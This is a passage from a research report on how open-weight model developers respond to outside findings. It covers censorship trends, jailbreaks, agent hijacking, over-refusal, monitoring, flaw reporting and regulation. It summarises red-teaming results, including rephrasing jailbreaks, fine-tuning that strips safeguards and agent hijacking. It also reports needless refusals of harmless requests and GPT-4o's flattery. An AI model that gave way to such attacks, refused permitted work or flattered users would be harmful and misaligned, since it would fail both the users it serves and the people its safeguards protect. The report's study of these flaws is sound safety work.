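Longer answers may explain much of the increase in state-aligned framing. Suppose text of a given length always has the same independent chance of containing such framing, and that chance is 4.8% for a 203-character answer. An answer *k* times as long then has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.048)^*k*. This calculation accounts for nearly all the framing in the second and third generations, but only about half of it in Qwen3.5. It is a simplification, and a model may write more because it is adding the official account. The increase is still real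 even if length caused part of it, because a user who reads an 800-character answer is exposed to everything in it.

Better recognition is another possible cause. A model can't give the official account of a person it can't identify in a photograph, so framing could increase if newer models recognise more people and events, even without any change in Alibaba's political training. The questions that named the subject would be a better basis for comparing generations because they don't require the model to recognise a picture.

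Yang and colleagues note that the models also differed in size, with 7, 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters, and that Qwen3.5 had a new architecture. The researchers switched off its reasoning mode so that written reasoning couldn't affect the comparison, but they couldn't separate the effects of size, architecture and political training. Four generations are also too few for a strong statistical test. Four different numbers can appear in 24 orders, two of which rise or fall steadily, so even a perfect trend has an 8.3% probability of arising by chance.

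The reported rates are probably too low, because the AI judges missed many state-aligned answers. Three human experts labelled 200 of the answers, and the researchers compared the majority view with the judges' labels. Claude identified only 44% of the answers that the experts marked as state-aligned, and the experts agreed with about 86% of the answers that Claude marked. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 46% and 95%.

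The trend could still be inaccurate. In the newest model, 75% of the framed answers openly endorsed the government's position, up from 47% in the oldest. If open endorsement is easier to spot, Claude may have caught a larger share of the framing in newer models, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. The experts also often disagreed about framing. Their agreement score was 0.39, compared with 0.97 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

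The study appeared after all four models and includes no explanation from Alibaba, so it can't show how the company responded to outside findings. It does show how a developer could appear to respond. Alibaba's third generation looks much better than its first if outsiders measure censorship by counting refusals, even though it gives less reliable answers.

Yang and colleagues could run a test from 2026 on a model from 2024 because the old weights were still available.

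### Other families

The evidence for most other open-weight families is too thin to tell whether developers learned from outside findings.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models on the same harmful requests. Mistral's Pixtral Large refused slightly fewer than Pixtral 12B. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially fewer than their predecessors, while Qwen Omni refused slightly more than Qwen VL Plus. A lower refusal rate can mean that a model has become more helpful or more dangerous, so the researchers recommend considering it together with how harmful the answers were. None of these changes is tied to a particular outside finding.

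On CAISI's test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The Chinese rate was about the same as R1-0528's. Quelle and colleagues later found political restrictions in Kimi K3, but they used different questions, so the two results don't show whether Moonshot loosened or tightened the restrictions.

Z.AI's GLM models may have become more secure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It was also probably harder to hijack than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Cisco had often broken an earlier model, GLM-4.5-Air, but with different attacks. Z.AI published no security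 results for GLM-5.2, so it isn't clear what the company changed or why.

For gpt-oss, the closest evidence of a change comes from OpenAI's closed models, which became much more resistant to the type of attack that Ye and Cui had found during the gpt-oss contest. This doesn't protect people who run gpt-oss unless OpenAI applies the same training to new open weights.

Meta's Muse Glimmer has been public only since August 2026. Anyone could test whether Meta's fix lasted by running *XSTest* and *OR-Bench* on it and on the old Llama models.

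### Watching for changes between releases

Companies can also change a model's behaviour without announcing a new release. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes. It repeats the same test biweekly and publishes the results on a website.

The researchers chose 421 topics. Of these, 401 came from the research areas of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 came from research on Chinese censorship. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on these topics and translated them into Chinese. AI Watchman prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat each text and records which ones they refuse. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is more likely to be a reaction to the topic itself.

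Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. The system also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 refused many more texts about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills. Dai and colleagues treat these coincidences as leads to investigate and don't claim to know the cause.

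A monitor like AI Watchman can date a change to within weeks, which makes it much easier to check whether the change followed a public report. But it records only refusals. R1's censorship appeared mostly in answers to direct questions, so a similar model could repeat every Wikipedia text and still mislead people who ask about the subject. AI Watchman would probably have missed most of what Yang and colleagues found in Qwen.

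Downloaded weights don't change by themselves, so only hosted services need this kind of monitoring, including those that run open models.

### Which flaws changed, and which are unknown

In this table, "no evidence" means that the available tests of the two models are too different to compare.

| Finding | Date of finding | Successor | Same test on both? | Result | Cause the developer acknowledged |
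|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 refuses harmless requests | August 2023 | Llama 3 | Yes, *OR-Bench* | Improved | Feedback from developers |
| Fine-tuning removes Llama 2's refusals | October 2023 | Llama 3 | Similar test with faster methods | No improvement | None known |
| Jailbreak prompts work on Llama 2 | July 2023 | Llama 3.1 | No | No evidence | None known |
| R1 censors political answers | January 2025 | R1-0528 | Yes, SpeechMap's 50 questions | Much worse in Chinese, slightly better in English | None known |
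| Jailbreaks work on R1 | January 2025 | R1-0528 | Yes, CAISI's test | Improved by six points at most | None known |
| DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack | September 2025 | V4 Pro | No | No evidence | None known |
| A public jailbreak works on V3.2 | Before V4 Pro's release | V4 Pro | Yes, the same jailbreak | No change | None known |
| Qwen models refuse or reframe sensitive subjects | August 2026, after all four releases | Three later generations | Yes, Yang and colleagues' test | Fewer refusals, much more framing | None known |
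| Kimi K2 Thinking repeats party talking points in Chinese | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | No | No evidence | None known |

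## Why do some findings lead to fixes and others not?

Developers have mostly fixed flaws when they agreed that something was wrong, knew a practical way to correct it, and risked losing customers if they didn't. All three conditions held for Meta when Llama 2 needlessly refused requests. DeepSeek may not consider R1's political censorship a flaw, and no developer knows a practical way to stop fine-tuning from removing safeguards. Poor reporting channels probably matter less in these cases, because the developers could read about the flaws in the news.

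### When the law requires the behaviour

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They prohibit, among other things, content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. An answer that repeats the official position on Taiwan may therefore be what a Chinese regulator wants. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tests models against these rules, so an answer that Naseh and colleagues counted as censored might score well on it.

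The Measures set up a process for finding and repairing flaws. Companies must give the public an easy way to complain and say how long a reply will take. A company that discovers illegal content must stop its model from generating it, correct the model with further training, and report to the authorities. If a user complains that a chatbot has described the Tiananmen Square killings accurately, the company may have to retrain it. More scrutiny could therefore make a Chinese model more censored. DeepSeek's R1 became more censored with the R1-0528 update, although there is no evidence that complaints caused the change.

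*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains how developers would show compliance under a draft national standard from May 2024. They test the model on their own bank of questions, which they update monthly, and it must refuse more than 95% of the questions it should refuse. These questions cover only political content and discrimination. NetEase, a company that sells compliance services, recommended aiming for at least 97% because local regulators often demanded more than the draft required. The authorities also run their own tests before approving a model.

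The draft didn't require red-teaming, so a model could pass its question tests and still be easy to jailbreak. This may help explain why DeepSeek's models had strict political controls but weak resistance to jailbreaks. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the final standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

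The final standard took effect in November 2025. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial website, it also requires that a model refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 legitimate questions. If this is accurate, developers can't pass by refusing everything that sounds political, so they have a reason to train models to give the official account instead. That would fit Qwen's shift from refusals to state-aligned framing. However, most of that shift came before the standard took effect, so the final standard can't be the whole explanation.

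Chinese law also doesn't fully explain censorship in downloadable weights. The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules apply to both open and closed models, but the duties fall on whoever provides the service. Alibaba censored QwQ-32B much more strictly on its website than in the downloadable version, so Chinese developers seem to have some choice. They may censor downloadable weights because training one model for both markets is cheaper.

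Liu and colleagues suggest another reason for broad restrictions. A developer that fears punishment for allowing a forbidden answer, but not for refusing an acceptable one, will tend to restrict too much. They couldn't separate this explanation from the effects of training data or ordinary safety training.

Perplexity, Microsoft and DeepSeek all started with the same R1 weights. Perplexity and Microsoft greatly reduced the censorship, while DeepSeek's own update increased it in Chinese. DeepSeek could probably have made a similar repair, so the difference more likely comes from what each company wanted or was allowed to do.

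### Weaknesses with no simple patch

Meta could reduce needless refusals by training Llama 3 on harmless questions that sounded dangerous. It couldn't protect the model's refusals from fine-tuning in the same way, because an attacker can change the weights after release. The problem was already known from Llama 2, but Volkov could still remove Llama 3's safeguards cheaply.

Jailbreaks are also hard to eliminate because people can phrase the same request in many ways. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to rephrase political requests that models had refused, with up to 64 attempts per request. In English, the search got the four Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the requests they had refused. Liu and colleagues consider this weakness a general property of safety training rather than something specific to political content. Their results are preliminary, but they found almost no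 relationship between how often a model refused a plain request and how well it resisted a rephrased one.

Rephrasing worked much less well against Claude and Gemini than against the Chinese models, so technical difficulty can't explain every weak model. CAISI found a similar gap between R1-0528 and American models when it used a common jailbreak. Filters on the American companies' servers may account for part of that gap. Even so, DeepSeek could have offered better filters for others to run, or spent more on training.

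OpenAI greatly reduced the success of the fake-reasoning attack on its closed models by training them against an automated attacker. This took sustained work but didn't require a complete solution to jailbreaks. A developer that won't do that work can still truthfully say that nobody has solved jailbreaks.

### Who bears the cost?

Developers learn much more from ordinary customer feedback about needless refusals than about jailbreaks. Customers notice a needless refusal immediately and can complain, write a bad review or switch to another model. Someone who succeeds with a jailbreak has no reason to complain, and the people harmed may have no connection to the developer.

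Defenses against jailbreaks can also increase needless refusals. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A filter that blocks 90 of the harmful requests but wrongly refuses 1% of the others will turn away about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. At 0.38%, the increase Anthropic measured for its improved classifiers, it will turn away about 3,800. Blocking the 90 harmful requests may be worth it to society, but the company loses customers and other people get most of the benefit.

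Developers of open-weight models often have less incentive to fix the problems researchers find. They may earn nothing from a downloaded copy, and they can't see how people misuse it. They may also expect, as Meta does, that companies building on their model will add safeguards. A developer that sells access to its own hosted version has more to lose, although it could protect that version with a filter and leave the weights unchanged.

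Commercial incentives may explain why Meta worked on needless refusals while DeepSeek failed to stop a public jailbreak from working on V4 Pro. But customer demand doesn't always favour safety. OpenAI's training on users' ratings may have encouraged GPT-4o's flattery. Public criticism probably changed OpenAI's incentive by making it embarrassing to keep a model that pleased users in the short term.

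Anthropic's spending on classifiers against biological and chemical weapons is harder to explain by customer demand alone. Few legitimate customers would notice if the classifiers were weaker. The company may have invested in them out of concern about its reputation, future regulation or the harm itself.

### Who receives a report?

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had forms for flaws in their own systems. Researchers often didn't know which form to use, or that OpenAI and Anthropic had one. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

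| Where people can report | Systems covered | What it accepts | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8 to 9 |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 |
| OpenAI's content report | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6 to 9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 |
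| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 |

The survey included no form from Meta, Mistral or a Chinese developer, but these companies may still have them, since the researchers looked only at prominent systems. In 2024, for example, Meta had a bug bounty for security research, though a security bounty may not accept reports about political censorship or a model that gives dangerous advice.

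It is often unclear who should receive a report about an open-weight model. The developer can change the next release, a hosting company can add a filter today, and someone who fine-tuned the model may have caused the flaw. A useful report would identify the exact copy, including who hosted it and whether anyone had compressed it. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave these details to an open text box.

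The compressed version of R1 1776, Perplexity's version of R1, failed a test that the uncompressed version passed. A report that named only R1 1776 might have led Perplexity to check the wrong copy. The company could fix the problem because outsiders had found it in the version that customers were using. A public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, possibly because no one had reported it to DeepSeek, although the company could also have seen it on social media.

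Flaws that affect many models create more work for the person who finds them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues had to notify several companies about their transferable attacks. If whoever finds a flaw notifies only one company, the others may not learn of it until somebody publishes it.

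FLARE-AI is a proposed standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The finder states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go through a separate process because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. For other flaws, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It produces a machine-readable report that the finder can send to several developers and databases at once.

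Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, and several organisations have agreed to connect to the system. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They consulted no developers from China and left the study of flaws that spread through fine-tuned models to future work, and these gaps are especially important for open weights.

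### What coordinated disclosure can do

Hall and colleagues distinguish coordinated disclosure from full disclosure, in which the finder immediately tells everyone how an attack works. Coordinated disclosure still ends in publication, which informs the people affected and lets other designers learn from the mistake. It also gives the developer a reason to act before the deadline.

Delaying publication works less well for released weights, because old copies will remain vulnerable on publication day. A delay can still protect customers of hosted models if someone tells the hosts about the flaw. The finder may therefore need to contact both the developer and the main hosting companies, and the current reporting forms make that cumbersome.

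### Protection for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asked companies to make two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who did research in good faith and followed the company's disclosure rules. Researchers would have to avoid harming users and keep any flaw they found private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

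The other promise was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Companies could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research.

Researchers partly avoided this problem by studying Llama 2 on their own machines, where Meta couldn't suspend an account. But Meta still claimed the right to decide whether they had acted in good faith and to revoke their permission to use the model, so they had no guarantee of legal protection.

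OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter supporting the idea, but that several other companies said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them.

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a shared framework that companies can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, said that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers doesn't necessarily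 cover all AI research.

These promises mainly deal with legal risk, so researchers may still lose their accounts. Wider protection would let more people look for flaws in closed models, which would reduce one advantage of open weights. It wouldn't require companies to fix the flaws people found.

### Legal duties to repair

The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from documentation duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk, which broadly means that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

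Developers of models with systemic risk must test them against attacks, assess and reduce those risks, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These duties still apply when developers publish the weights.

DeepSeek-R1 was probably below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter used, per token. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

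6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold. R1's additional training would have increased the total, but probably not enough to triple it. Unless the Commission designated the model, outsiders' findings about R1 would not have triggered the systemic-risk duties.

Those duties also don't cover every flaw. A developer must reduce systemic risks, but this wouldn't normally require it to fix a model's needless refusals. A serious incident involves actual harm, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak before it causes harm hasn't necessarily found a reportable incident. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" more broadly to include problems that haven't yet caused harm.

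The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw a model, and can fine developers that don't comply, but withdrawing a model wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether they lead to fixes.

Chinese law is more direct about correcting models, but mainly for prohibited content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that China still had no comprehensive AI law. China's revised safety framework mentioned risks from agents, but no specific rules had followed. This fits the findings that DeepSeek's censorship increased while its agents were vulnerable to hijacking. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the United States had no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models.

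### When the developer does nothing

Supporters of open weights can reply that findings are useful even if the developer ignores them, because users can choose another model and governments can act. This reply is most convincing when the person choosing the model is also the one at risk. A company planning to build an email agent has a strong reason to avoid DeepSeek's models after reading CAISI's results on hijacking. Someone who wants uncensored answers about Chinese politics can choose one of the retrained versions of R1.

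The reply is weaker for jailbreaks that help people build weapons. The potential victims don't choose which model an attacker uses, and a public ranking may even help the attacker find the one that is easiest to jailbreak. Publication can still help hosting companies decide which models need extra filters.

Governments can repeat outsiders' tests, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models, and use the results when they buy AI systems or set rules for hosts. They don't need the developer's cooperation for this. But they may also use their power to restrict information. China's Interim Measures let the authorities take technical action against foreign AI services that break China's content rules, so a public finding that a foreign model accurately answers questions about Tiananmen Square could lead them to block it.
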